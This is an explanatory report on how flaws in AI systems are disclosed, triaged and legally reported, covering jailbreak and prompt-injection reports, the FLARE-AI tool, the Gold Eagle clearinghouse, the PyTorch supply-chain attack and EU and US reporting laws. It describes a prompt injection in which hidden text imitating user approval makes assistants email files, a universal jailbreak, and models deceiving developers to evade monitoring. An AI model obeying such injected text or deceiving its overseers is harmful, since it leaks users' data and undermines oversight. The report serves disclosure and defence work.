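GitHub treated Guan's prompt injection as an architectural limitation, so adopters themselves have to restrict what the agent can reach. An agent that ignores all text from outsiders would be safer but less useful. In its disclosure policy, which Piao and colleagues quote, GitHub accepts some low risks as a trade-off between security and usability. An adopter whose agent holds valuable keys may judge the risk differently.

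Other reports get no decision. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper told xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. The company's bounty rules exclude model issues and direct people to the email address he had used. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say whether the company later fixed the flaw.

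Google says it doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they found nowhere to describe the method behind a jailbreak and no way to track a report. They also dispute that fixes require long-term work, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They are probably right that a quick partial fix is often possible. Google is right that such a fix may not last, but it would still protect people in the meantime.

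### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released on 1 July 2026, is meant to make it easier to report a flaw to several organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that filling in forms to notify a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

In the survey behind the tool, Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know about the existing reporting channels or which one applied to their flaw. Scope rules are also hard to follow. Google, for example, defines four types of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability reward programme. Recipients of flaw reports said they need to know whether a flaw is already public, but only CERT/CC and Google ask for this on their forms.

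The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the tool stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which later questions appear. Only six fields are required, and the longest version has about 30.

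The reporter names the affected systems, and the tool suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive the report. The reporter can change this list. The tool then prepares one report in a format that other organisations' software can read, and can convert it to the layout a particular recipient uses. By default, the tool keeps no copy on its server. If the flaw is still unfixed, the reporter should remove public incident databases from the list until the embargo ends.

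There is little evidence yet of how well FLARE-AI works. During development, security researchers used prototypes to report flaws they had already found, and the designers fixed some of the problems the researchers ran into, such as a missing "unknown" option. Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on reporting rates and handling times to future research. At launch the tool was still a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. According to Carnegie Mellon University, it connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's coordination platform, so for now it may be most useful as a simple way to reach CERT/CC. The tool can deliver a report to several companies, but it can't make them agree on an embargo.

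### Safe harbour for researchers

A safe harbour is a provider's promise not to take legal action against people who test its products in good faith and follow stated rules. In a good one, the provider also promises not to close their accounts.

Researchers have a strong case for asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to penalise good-faith testing. Testing for jailbreaks usually means requesting output that the provider's usage policy forbids, so an honest tester can look like an attacker. Existing promises may not help, because they are part of security programmes from which many providers exclude jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour terms in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. Shared flaws make the problem worse because one provider can't authorise tests on another's systems. A researcher who finds a flaw in one provider's model and responsibly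 checks models from three others may break the rules of all four.

Providers have reason to hesitate, because an attacker who gets caught could claim to be a researcher, and a real researcher could publish dangerous output before the provider has blocked the technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a risk could help prove negligence in a later lawsuit.

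Clear conditions would deal with most of this. A provider can require researchers to use their own accounts, stop once they have proved the flaw, report it promptly and keep dangerous output private. Someone who claims to be doing research only after getting caught wouldn't meet these conditions. Providers' fear of lawsuits is harder to remove, but ignoring a report gives them little protection, because the researcher still has a record of sending it. No provider can waive the criminal law, so testers need separate legal advice before working on material that is illegal to possess.

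### An invented timeline

In this invented example, Alder, Birch and Cedar run AI assistants on their own servers. Dogwood publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A researcher finds that an assistant will email files to a stranger if a shared document contains hidden text imitating a record of the user's approval.

| Day | What happens | Who knows |
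|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alder's assistant sends out a dummy file in 18 of 50 tries | The researcher |
| 2 | The attack also works on Birch, Cedar and a downloaded copy of Dogwood's model | The researcher |
| 3 | The researcher reports the flaw to a coordinator and all four companies; the coordinator proposes publication on day 48 | The researcher, the coordinator and the four security teams |
| 10 | Cedar asks for 90 days; the coordinator keeps day 48 because Cedar can restrict outgoing email before then | No change |
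| 14 | The coordinator tells two hosting companies that run Dogwood's model for many customers | The hosting companies join the group |
| 20 | Alder adds a filter and doesn't announce it | No change |
| 34 | Birch adds a filter; Cedar makes users approve each outgoing file on a separate screen; Dogwood trains a new version | No change |
| 40 | The researcher and coordinator retest everything with reworded attacks | No change |
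| 46 | ISACs and national CSIRTs receive the pattern in confidence, so they can prepare warnings | The warning bodies join the group |
| 48 | Everyone publishes together, and Dogwood releases its new version; the working attack text stays private | The public |

Alder is right to fix the flaw early and stay quiet. Outsiders can't download its model to compare the old and new versions, so the fix reveals less about the flaw than a software patch would. If Alder announced the fix on day 20, attackers would have four weeks to try exploiting the same flaw in its competitors' models. Anyone could download Dogwood's new version and compare it with the old one, so Dogwood should hold the release until day 48 unless the flaw leaks or attacks begin.

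Suppose instead that someone posts the working attack on day 25. The coordinator confirms that it works, contacts everyone within hours and ends the embargo that day. Birch and Cedar haven't finished their fixes, so they temporarily stop their assistants from emailing files. The hosting companies do the same for the assistants they run, and the warning bodies receive the attack pattern immediately. If the leak were only a rumour that a flaw exists, the group could keep the details private but publish earlier than planned.

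Dogwood can't repair or switch off the copies that people have already downloaded, or find out who has them, because those copies run without contacting Dogwood. It can remove the old version from its website, but others may have reposted it or trained it further. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, warns that disclosure planning now needs to account for such modified copies. Some of them may keep the flaw for years.

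The public notice therefore has to help people who continue to use the old model. It should name the affected version, explain how to recognise modified copies where possible, and tell them to put the approval step in ordinary software, so that text in a document can't pass for an approval. That protection would work even if the model still treated the false approval as real.

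## How central bodies check, rank and pass on reports

A disclosure coordinator usually works on one flaw with a known group of companies. A national body such as CISA also receives reports from organisations that don't know of one another. Its staff have to work out which reports describe the same problem, which are true and who else needs a warning. Checking reports is slow, and in 2026 AI models began finding flaws much faster than people could check them. The US government responded with the Gold Eagle clearinghouse.

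### CISA's steps, applied to the PyTorch attack

According to the JCDC playbook, CISA analysts combine a voluntary report with related reports and check it, remove details that identify the victim, and add context. Then they act on it, usually by warning others. If this isn't enough, CISA brings the affected organisations together for closer coordination.

An attack on PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for building AI models, is a useful case for following these steps. PyTorch's daily test version relied on a component called torchtriton, which the project kept in its own package store. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public store for Python software. The installation tool gave the public store priority, so people who installed the test version on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package. When it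 ran, it collected files from the user's computer, including login keys, and sent them out inside DNS queries, the requests computers make to look up internet addresses. The ordinary release was not affected.

The playbook appeared two years later, so the following is how its steps would apply, not a record of what CISA did.

**Combining and checking.** Suppose a company notices odd DNS queries, a university finds an unfamiliar file on a research computer, and PyTorch's developers discover that a public package has the same name as their own package, torchtriton. These look like three separate problems until an analyst traces the queries and the file to the public package. The analyst can then compare that package with the genuine one and run it on an isolated machine to see what it sends and where.

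**Removing victim details**

CISA can share the package name, the dates and the attacker's internet domain without exposing anyone, because they are the same for every victim. Raw logs are riskier to share because the malware hid stolen files in its DNS queries. An organisation that shared its full DNS log could also be sharing its own stolen data in scrambled form.

**Adding context.** A company given only the domain name could block the traffic, but wouldn't know to look for the package or replace its keys. An analyst would add the affected dates and operating system, and point out that people who install test versions of PyTorch are often AI developers with access to valuable models and data. The analyst would also describe the general pattern, in which an attacker publishes a package under a name that another organisation uses privately, so that any company with private packages can check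 for it.

PyTorch's developers did most of the repair themselves. They renamed the component, reserved the old name on PyPI, and published a command users could run to check for the malicious package. A central body could have warned other projects with the same weakness and reached people who don't read PyTorch's announcements, but it couldn't have made the repairs faster.

**Closer coordination.** The attack lasted five days and affected only a test version of PyTorch, so routine warnings were probably enough. If the attacker had reached the ordinary release or begun using the stolen keys to break into AI companies, CISA would have had reason to put PyTorch, PyPI, cloud companies and the victims in regular contact, so that one could cancel keys while another traced the attacker.

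### The rise in bug reports

An analyst could spend a day on a case like PyTorch, and AI models now find many possible flaws. Anthropic gave a group of companies early access to its Mythos model in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*, the programme reportedly found 10,000 significant vulnerabilities in one month.

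The public catalogue is growing too. In February FIRST, the association that maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, predicted about 59,000 CVE identifiers for 2026. GitLab's *What CISA's new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* reports that FIRST had raised this forecast to roughly 66,000 by mid-year. The 12% rise is between two forecasts for the same year, so it doesn't measure annual growth. It is also a poor guide to the number of reports, because false and duplicate reports take up people's time but don't receive identifiers.

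Organisations were already slow to install fixes, and finding more flaws won't make anyone safer if they stay this slow. GitLab, which sells tools for this work, cites Verizon's finding that the median time to fully patch a flaw known to be under attack rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws.

The burden is heaviest on volunteers. According to IT Brew's *PHP vulnerability shows need for open-source maintenance*, one person or a small group maintains many open-source products, and nearly every company depends on some of them. The article describes a severe flaw that OpenAI and a team of researchers found in PHP, a programming language used on many websites. The flaw had existed since 2014. US agencies including the NSA and FBI told users to patch their systems or take them offline.

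False reports and accurate ones cause volunteers different problems. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data transfer tool curl, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after fewer than one in twenty of the previous year's reports described a real vulnerability. He and his colleagues had to read the false reports to rule them out. But open-source developers also told Cybersecurity Dive that some AI-generated reports are startlingly accurate. An accurate report takes longer to deal with because the maintainer has to write, test and release a fix, often before a disclosure date that someone else has set.

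### What the executive order says about Gold Eagle

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 2(d), printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form "an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" together with AI companies and infrastructure operators that chose to take part. The secretary had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse has three groups of tasks:

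- It coordinates scanning, so that two teams don't spend money searching the same code while nobody looks at another important program.
- It finds software vulnerabilities and validates them.
- It ranks and coordinates repairs, and helps distribute the patches.

The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, and named the agencies involved as the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security, its agency CISA, and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). Gold Eagle is housed in the Treasury, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. In *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), K&L Gates infers from the Treasury's public statements that banks and other financial institutions will get attention first.

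The order has little legal force. Nobody has to send Gold Eagle anything, and the agencies' work depends on money that Congress has made available. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company can't sue under it if its report isn't read.

Other parts of section 2 could help with repairs. CISA must make it easier for state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to obtain security tools. The White House budget office must look for existing grants that could fund AI vulnerability detection, and the government's personnel office must expand hiring of security specialists. Section 3 covers government access to the most capable models.

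Gold Eagle mainly handles flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. A memory error in a browser clearly qualifies, but a jailbreak that produces forbidden text doesn't. A coding agent that leaks keys is a less clear case. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites a legal definition of "security vulnerability" that covers any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help defeat a security control. That seems broad enough to include the coding agent, so an adopter can reasonably report the leak, but shouldn't expect a clearinghouse built for software bugs to test it many times.

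### How a report moves through it

Officials have described Gold Eagle's relationship to VINCE, CERT/CC's reporting platform, in different ways. At the launch they presented VINCE as the programme's core, where anyone could submit a flaw. In August CISA described Gold Eagle as software that adds to VINCE by taking in reports, validating them and removing duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then open a case in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

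Under both descriptions, someone with a finding that needs wider coordination can submit it through VINCE. Automated tools then sort the reports, and CERT/CC receives those that may need coordinated disclosure. The process described earlier for telling affected companies and agreeing on an embargo starts only then.

### What Gold Eagle has done since July

The White House said on launch day that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking vulnerabilities. On 28 October Jay Gazlay, CISA's acting associate director for vulnerability management, said it was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI sorting the incoming reports (MeriTalk's *CISA Official*). This suggests it wasn't yet working at that scale.

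A White House statement on 25 November again described Gold Eagle's purpose. EdexLive's summary of the statement, *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, mentions no results. The government has not published how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many were false or duplicates, or how many led to a patch. It also has not published a budget or a list of participating companies.

A few participants have identified themselves. Anthropic said it would take part. According to WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, the water sector's ISAC is involved and plans to pass relevant findings to its members, who can also apply to join directly. Warnings through the ISAC are probably more useful to a small water utility than direct membership, because the ISAC will already have picked out the ones that concern water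 systems.

### What experts doubted in August

A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive asked security specialists what Gold Eagle could achieve. They were most sceptical about scanning. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, pointed out that coordination works only on those who take part, and researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. She thought the government could more realistically stop its own agencies from duplicating one another's scans. The gain would be modest, but the government can do this without anyone else's agreement.

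Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, called the concern about validation "probably a bit outdated" because organisations using Mythos and similar models have become much better at separating real flaws from nonsense. Joshua Copeland of the AI company Crescendo disagreed, telling TechTarget that Gold Eagle needs minimum standards of evidence and independent technical checks. Lorenc may be right about skilled teams with the best models, but Copeland's checks still seem necessary because VINCE accepts reports from anyone, including people who paste a weaker model's output into the form.

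Moussouris was more worried about CERT/CC's capacity. She said it lacked the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute, the part of Carnegie Mellon University that includes CERT/CC, replied that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before they reach CERT/CC. That would help with sorting, but he didn't say whether there would be more people to handle the remaining cases.

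CISA is short of people too. It had nearly 1,000 fewer employees in November than in January 2025, according to congressional hearing figures reported in MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. The White House says CISA has added more than 200 people in critical roles and expects to add more than 400 in the coming months. It hasn't said how many will work on vulnerability reports.

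Like any collection of unpatched flaws, Gold Eagle's database is a target. Moussouris pointed out that attackers could break into it instead of more than a thousand separate projects. To reduce the risk, the operators could store working exploits separately from the reports, give each reviewer access only to assigned cases, and delete exploit code once users have the patch.

Several critics thought the government had put the wrong agency in charge. Moussouris said the Treasury had no experience of coordinating vulnerabilities and lacked the trust that CERT/CC and CISA had built with researchers. The main argument for the Treasury is its ties to large banks, which were among the first companies to use Mythos. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, saw no need for a new programme. He said Congress had already given this role to CISA, so the government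 should restore CISA's staff and partnerships.

Private organisations have built similar services, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and Lightwell, which IBM and Red Hat run. CISA says Gold Eagle will supplement private efforts, not replace them. Lorenc, whose company runs one of these services, expects people to go to Gold Eagle when a flaw needs national coordination, but not as a first step. This division of work seems sensible, provided the services can detect when they hold the same report.

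The experts were more hopeful about patches. The government often knows which industries criminals and foreign spies are targeting, and can use this to tell developers what to fix first and operators what to install. It could also tell users about patches that other users have written for software that its makers no longer support. Moussouris said that checking reports before they reach maintainers, removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected would have "real value if it is executed well".

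Companies may still hold back their most important findings. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief now at Keeper Security, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that companies had seen little detail about how the government would protect them. He thought they would hesitate most over flaws that had no fix yet, where early coordination matters most. Gold Eagle relies on the 2015 sharing law, which could lapse again in December.

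### How false reports and duplicates use up reviewers

An example with invented numbers shows why sorting matters. Suppose a team of ten reviewers has 300 hours a week to check reports. A new, genuine flaw takes five hours to confirm, a false report takes two hours to reject, and a duplicate takes one hour to recognise. In the last column, software removes 80% of duplicates and false reports before a person sees them, but also wrongly discards 5% of genuine flaws.

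| Each week | Before the surge | During the surge | Surge with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine new flaws reaching reviewers | 40 | 60 | 57 |
| Duplicates reaching reviewers | 20 | 90 | 18 |
| False reports reaching reviewers | 40 | 150 | 30 |
| Hours of work | 300 | 690 | 363 |
| Genuine flaws confirmed | 40 | 26 | 47 |

During the surge, reviewers who take reports in order of arrival get through only 43% of them. They confirm fewer genuine flaws than before, even though more are coming in. The queue grows by about 170 reports a week, so after eight weeks a new report would wait more than ten weeks for review.

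The filter cuts the number of extra reviewers the team would need to keep up from 13 to about two. But it also rejects reports of three genuine flaws a week, and nobody will notice unless someone regularly rechecks a sample of the rejected reports.

Even if a filter removed every false report, the 60 genuine flaws would still take all 300 hours. If models improve and produce fewer false reports but more true ones, a filter will save less time and the team will still fall behind.

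Reviewers could then ask for better evidence, such as a working demonstration. If this cut the time to confirm a flaw from five hours to two and a half, confirming the 60 genuine flaws would take 150 hours instead of 300. Requiring a demonstration, though, would turn away people who can recognise a dangerous flaw but can't write an exploit for it. A better rule would put reports with a demonstration in a faster queue and still accept the others.

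### Deciding which flaws come first

Gazlay said in October that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored" and that he needs proof of a flaw's likely impact before telling anyone to act. He recommends starting with systems that face the internet and with flaws that attackers have already exploited. For example, a flaw that lets an outsider run code on a public web server should come before one in a program that only a few employees can reach.

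But his own team used a frontier model to turn a relatively minor flaw, which could only interrupt a service, into one that let an attacker run code remotely. A clearinghouse should therefore keep the reports it ranks low and look at them again when a new technique appears or when another flaw could be combined with the ones they describe.

A central ranking also can't account for each organisation's systems. Gazlay urges agencies to keep a full list of their technology and to ask suppliers for a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. A hospital with both can check within minutes whether a warning concerns it, when its staff might otherwise spend days looking for a component they don't have.

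### The record of Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA already has experience with a large automated exchange. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which began in 2016, passes indicators between the government and participating organisations in the STIX format. It is free, and by default recipients don't learn who sent an indicator.

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general has audited AIS several times, and reports in 2020 and 2022 found that many indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them. A company that receives only an internet address can't tell what an attacker used it for or whether blocking it would cut off a legitimate service.

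Its supply of information was also unreliable. The inspector general reported in September 2024 that the number of indicators shared through AIS fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. One important federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns, and CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. A 2025 audit found that the volume had recovered, but that CISA depended on a few contributors.

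Gold Eagle could have both problems. If a few AI companies supply most of its reports, it will lose much of its input when one of them leaves, perhaps after a dispute with the government. A large number of cases also won't show that it is working, just as millions of indicators didn't show that AIS was working.

### Measuring whether central triage works

Moussouris urged the government to set a baseline now, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". Four measures would be enough to start.

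| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to warning | Days from the first report until recipients have advice they can use | An average of finished cases leaves out the reports still waiting |
| Time to fix | Days from report to patch, and separately from patch to installation | A quick patch looks like success even if few users install it |
| Duplicates removed | The share of duplicates that never reach a maintainer | The software may merge two different flaws, and one then goes unfixed |
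| Attacks prevented | How often attackers exploit flaws the body handled, compared with similar flaws it didn't | The body may choose the most dangerous flaws, which attackers would exploit more often anyway |

Time to warning is the easiest of these measures to distort. Suppose a body receives ten reports, sends warnings about six within two days, and still hasn't looked at the other four after two months. Its average for finished cases is two days or less, but that leaves out the four still waiting. The body should also publish how many reports are waiting and how old they are.

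When measuring time to fix, whether a patch arrives before attackers exploit the flaw matters as much as the number of days it takes. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits. A clearinghouse could therefore make a large difference by cutting ten days from the wait for a patch, but if it cut only two, the patch would often still be too late. When no patch can arrive in time, the clearinghouse should instead measure how quickly users received a temporary protection.

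Recipients can report what they did with a warning, although nobody can directly count the attacks it prevented. In a case like PyTorch, CISA could ask how many organisations found the malicious package, how many replaced their keys, and how many did so before anyone used the stolen ones. Blocked connections to the attacker's domain would be further evidence. The results would leave out organisations that never reply, so CISA should publish the response rate alongside the figures.

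VINCE's records from before July 2026 could provide a baseline for the first two measures. The government could also compare sectors if it starts with finance. If banks began patching the same software faster after joining, while water utilities that hadn't joined kept to their old pace, Gold Eagle would be a plausible cause. Because banks have more money and staff, comparing how much each sector improves would be more useful than comparing how fast each one patches.

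## What providers and adopters must report, and by when

Most of the sharing described so far is voluntary. An organisation that finds a weakness in an AI product before anyone has exploited it can usually decide whom to tell and when. Once an attacker uses the weakness, or someone suffers serious harm, several laws require a report within hours or days. These reports go to public authorities and sometimes to customers, but none of the laws below requires a company to warn its competitors.

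| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | First deadline | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Attackers exploit a flaw in the product, or a severe incident affects its security | 24 hours | In force since 11 September 2026 |
| NIS2 (EU) | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including healthcare | A significant incident | 24 hours | In force through national laws |
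| GDPR (EU) | The organisation that decides how personal data is used | A data breach that may put people at risk | 72 hours | In force |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (EU) | The provider | A serious incident | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models (EU) | The provider | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | In force |
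| CIRCIA (US) | Many organisations in 16 infrastructure sectors | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | Final rule under White House review |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the largest AI models | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Developers of the largest AI models | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

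### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. Most of its requirements start in December 2027, but manufacturers must already report, even for products they sold years ago. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that this duty continues after they stop supporting a product.

Manufacturers must report any "actively exploited vulnerability" in their products. The official text on EUR-Lex defines this as one with reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The researchers who demonstrated the coding-agent flaws described earlier weren't malicious, so their findings alone wouldn't trigger the duty. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents, meaning those that could weaken the product's protection of important data or functions, or let malicious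 code run in the product or on a user's network.

Within 24 hours, the manufacturer must send an early warning, mainly to tell the authorities that something has happened and in which EU countries the product is available. Within 72 hours, it must describe the general nature of the flaw or incident and say what users can do about it. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due within 14 days of "a corrective or mitigating measure" becoming available. For an AI product, a new filter probably counts as a mitigating measure even if the underlying weakness remains, so the 14 days could start before the weakness is fixed. For a severe incident, the final report is due within one month of the 72-hour notification.

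The manufacturer must also inform affected users. If it doesn't do so in time, the national CSIRT may tell them itself.

Reports go through a single website that ENISA opened on 11 September. The manufacturer picks one national CSIRT as coordinator, generally in the country where it makes most of its product security decisions. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), a report to the wrong CSIRT may be invalid, in which case the manufacturer has to resubmit it. The website has no automated connection yet, so someone has to type each report into a form. A provider should register its staff and work out which country's CSIRT to use before it has anything to report.

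Many AI products fall outside the Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's guidance of July 2026, software that runs only on the supplier's servers usually counts as a service, not a product. A chatbot that people reach only through a website is therefore usually exempt. A coding agent that people install is covered, and so are the manufacturer's servers if the agent can't perform one of its functions without them.

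The Act is less clear about downloadable models, because it defines software as computer code and a model file consists mostly of numbers. The program that runs the model clearly qualifies as software. The Commission's guidance mentions the overlap with the AI Act but leaves the details to possible later guidance.

An adopter that sells a provider's agent under its own brand becomes a manufacturer and takes on the manufacturer's reporting duties, even if it wrote none of the code. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they still have to report.

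### NIS2 and the GDPR

NIS2 is the EU's main cybersecurity law for organisations that provide important services, such as hospitals, power companies and banks. It is a directive, so each country applies it through its own legislation and can set some of the details. It matters to adopters because the organisation whose service is affected must report the incident, even if another company made the faulty product.

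An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. Under the articles reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, the early warning must state, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report one month after that.

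NIS2 has no separate category for AI providers, though some may count as cloud or managed service companies, which have more precise thresholds under Implementing Regulation 2024/2690. According to Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive*, an incident is significant if it could cause a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The theft of trade secrets also counts. Stealing a leading model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would plausibly meet both criteria.

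The GDPR requires a separate report if personal data leaks, disappears or changes without authorisation. The organisation that decides how the data is used must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people concerned. A provider that handles the data on an adopter's behalf must inform the adopter without undue delay, but the GDPR sets no deadline in hours.

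### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act deals mainly with harm. For a high-risk AI system, a "serious incident" is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report to the national market surveillance authority as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. An adopter that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authority.

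These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as emergency patient triage. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The incident-reporting article is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems were postponed. Providers therefore appear to have little to report under it before December 2027.

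The postponement doesn't apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, any provider whose model poses "systemic risk" has had to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories send a first report within two days if their model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within 10 for a death and within 15 for other serious harm. The five-day deadline expressly covers theft of model weights. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but companies that haven't signed must still follow the AI Act.

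### CIRCIA and the state laws in the US

US infrastructure operators don't yet have a general federal duty to report cyberattacks. Congress ordered one in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), but the duty depends on a detailed rule from CISA. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October and that it was still under review on 11 November. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the rule is expected to take effect in early 2027.

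Under the 2024 draft, an organisation would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred. The incident must actually endanger a system or its information, so a near miss wouldn't count. About 316,000 organisations would have to comply, including hospitals and communications providers, according to a security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). Many objected that the scope was too broad, and the final number could be lower.

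Until the rule takes effect, most companies can choose whether to report to CISA. CISA's new form, released on 9 November, uses the categories of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary systems, so anyone reporting a prompt injection should add the matching ATLAS identifier in the description. Other federal reporting duties already apply. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* points out that certain defence contractors have 72 hours to report to the Department of War, and that publicly traded companies have four days to file a disclosure with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Those four days are business days, counted from when the company decides that the incident matters to investors.

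California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four situations:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk results in harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured
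- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's definitions but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. A developer covered by both laws should plan for the New York deadline, since it has to gather much the same facts for each.

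### Attacks on AI and dangerous model failures

The two state laws require little reporting of ordinary attacks on AI systems. If a criminal used prompt injection to steal files from thousands of companies, California's law might not require anyone to report it. The EU's cybersecurity laws would often cover that theft, but they would not cover a model that behaves dangerously without affecting any product's security or any important service.

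| Event | Likely compulsory reports |
|---|---|
| A researcher shows that hidden text can make an installed agent leak keys, and no attacker has used the method | None |
| Attackers use the method on the agent's customers in the EU | Cyber Resilience Act for the provider; NIS2 for a covered adopter if the incident is significant; GDPR if personal data leaks |
| An installed agent deletes patient records by mistake | GDPR, and NIS2 if the incident is significant; possibly the Cyber Resilience Act, because a severe incident doesn't require an attacker |
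| A jailbreak makes a chatbot write offensive text | Usually none |
| A thief copies a leading model's weights, and nobody is hurt | The EU code of practice for signatories; not SB 53 |
| A model deceives its developer and evades monitoring in a way that shows catastrophic risk | SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 |
| A triage system ranks an emergency patient wrongly, and the patient dies | AI Act from December 2027 |

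A thief who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it without supervision. Most surprisingly, California requires the developer to report the theft only after someone is hurt, when a warning is far less useful. A developer whose weights are stolen should tell the government and other developers even if it has no duty to do so.

### When an organisation becomes "aware"

Under the EU's cybersecurity laws, the reporting period starts when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, which can be later than the first suspicious event. According to a recital to Regulation 2024/2690, reproduced by Springlex (2024), an organisation counts as aware once an initial assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a significant incident has occurred. The Commission applies the same test to the Cyber Resilience Act.

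Addleshaw Goddard warns that a customer complaint or a media report "starts the clock in the same way" as a discovery by the manufacturer. This is right if the complaint contains convincing evidence. If it is only an allegation, the manufacturer must first assess it promptly. A company can't postpone the deadline by leaving the complaint unread.

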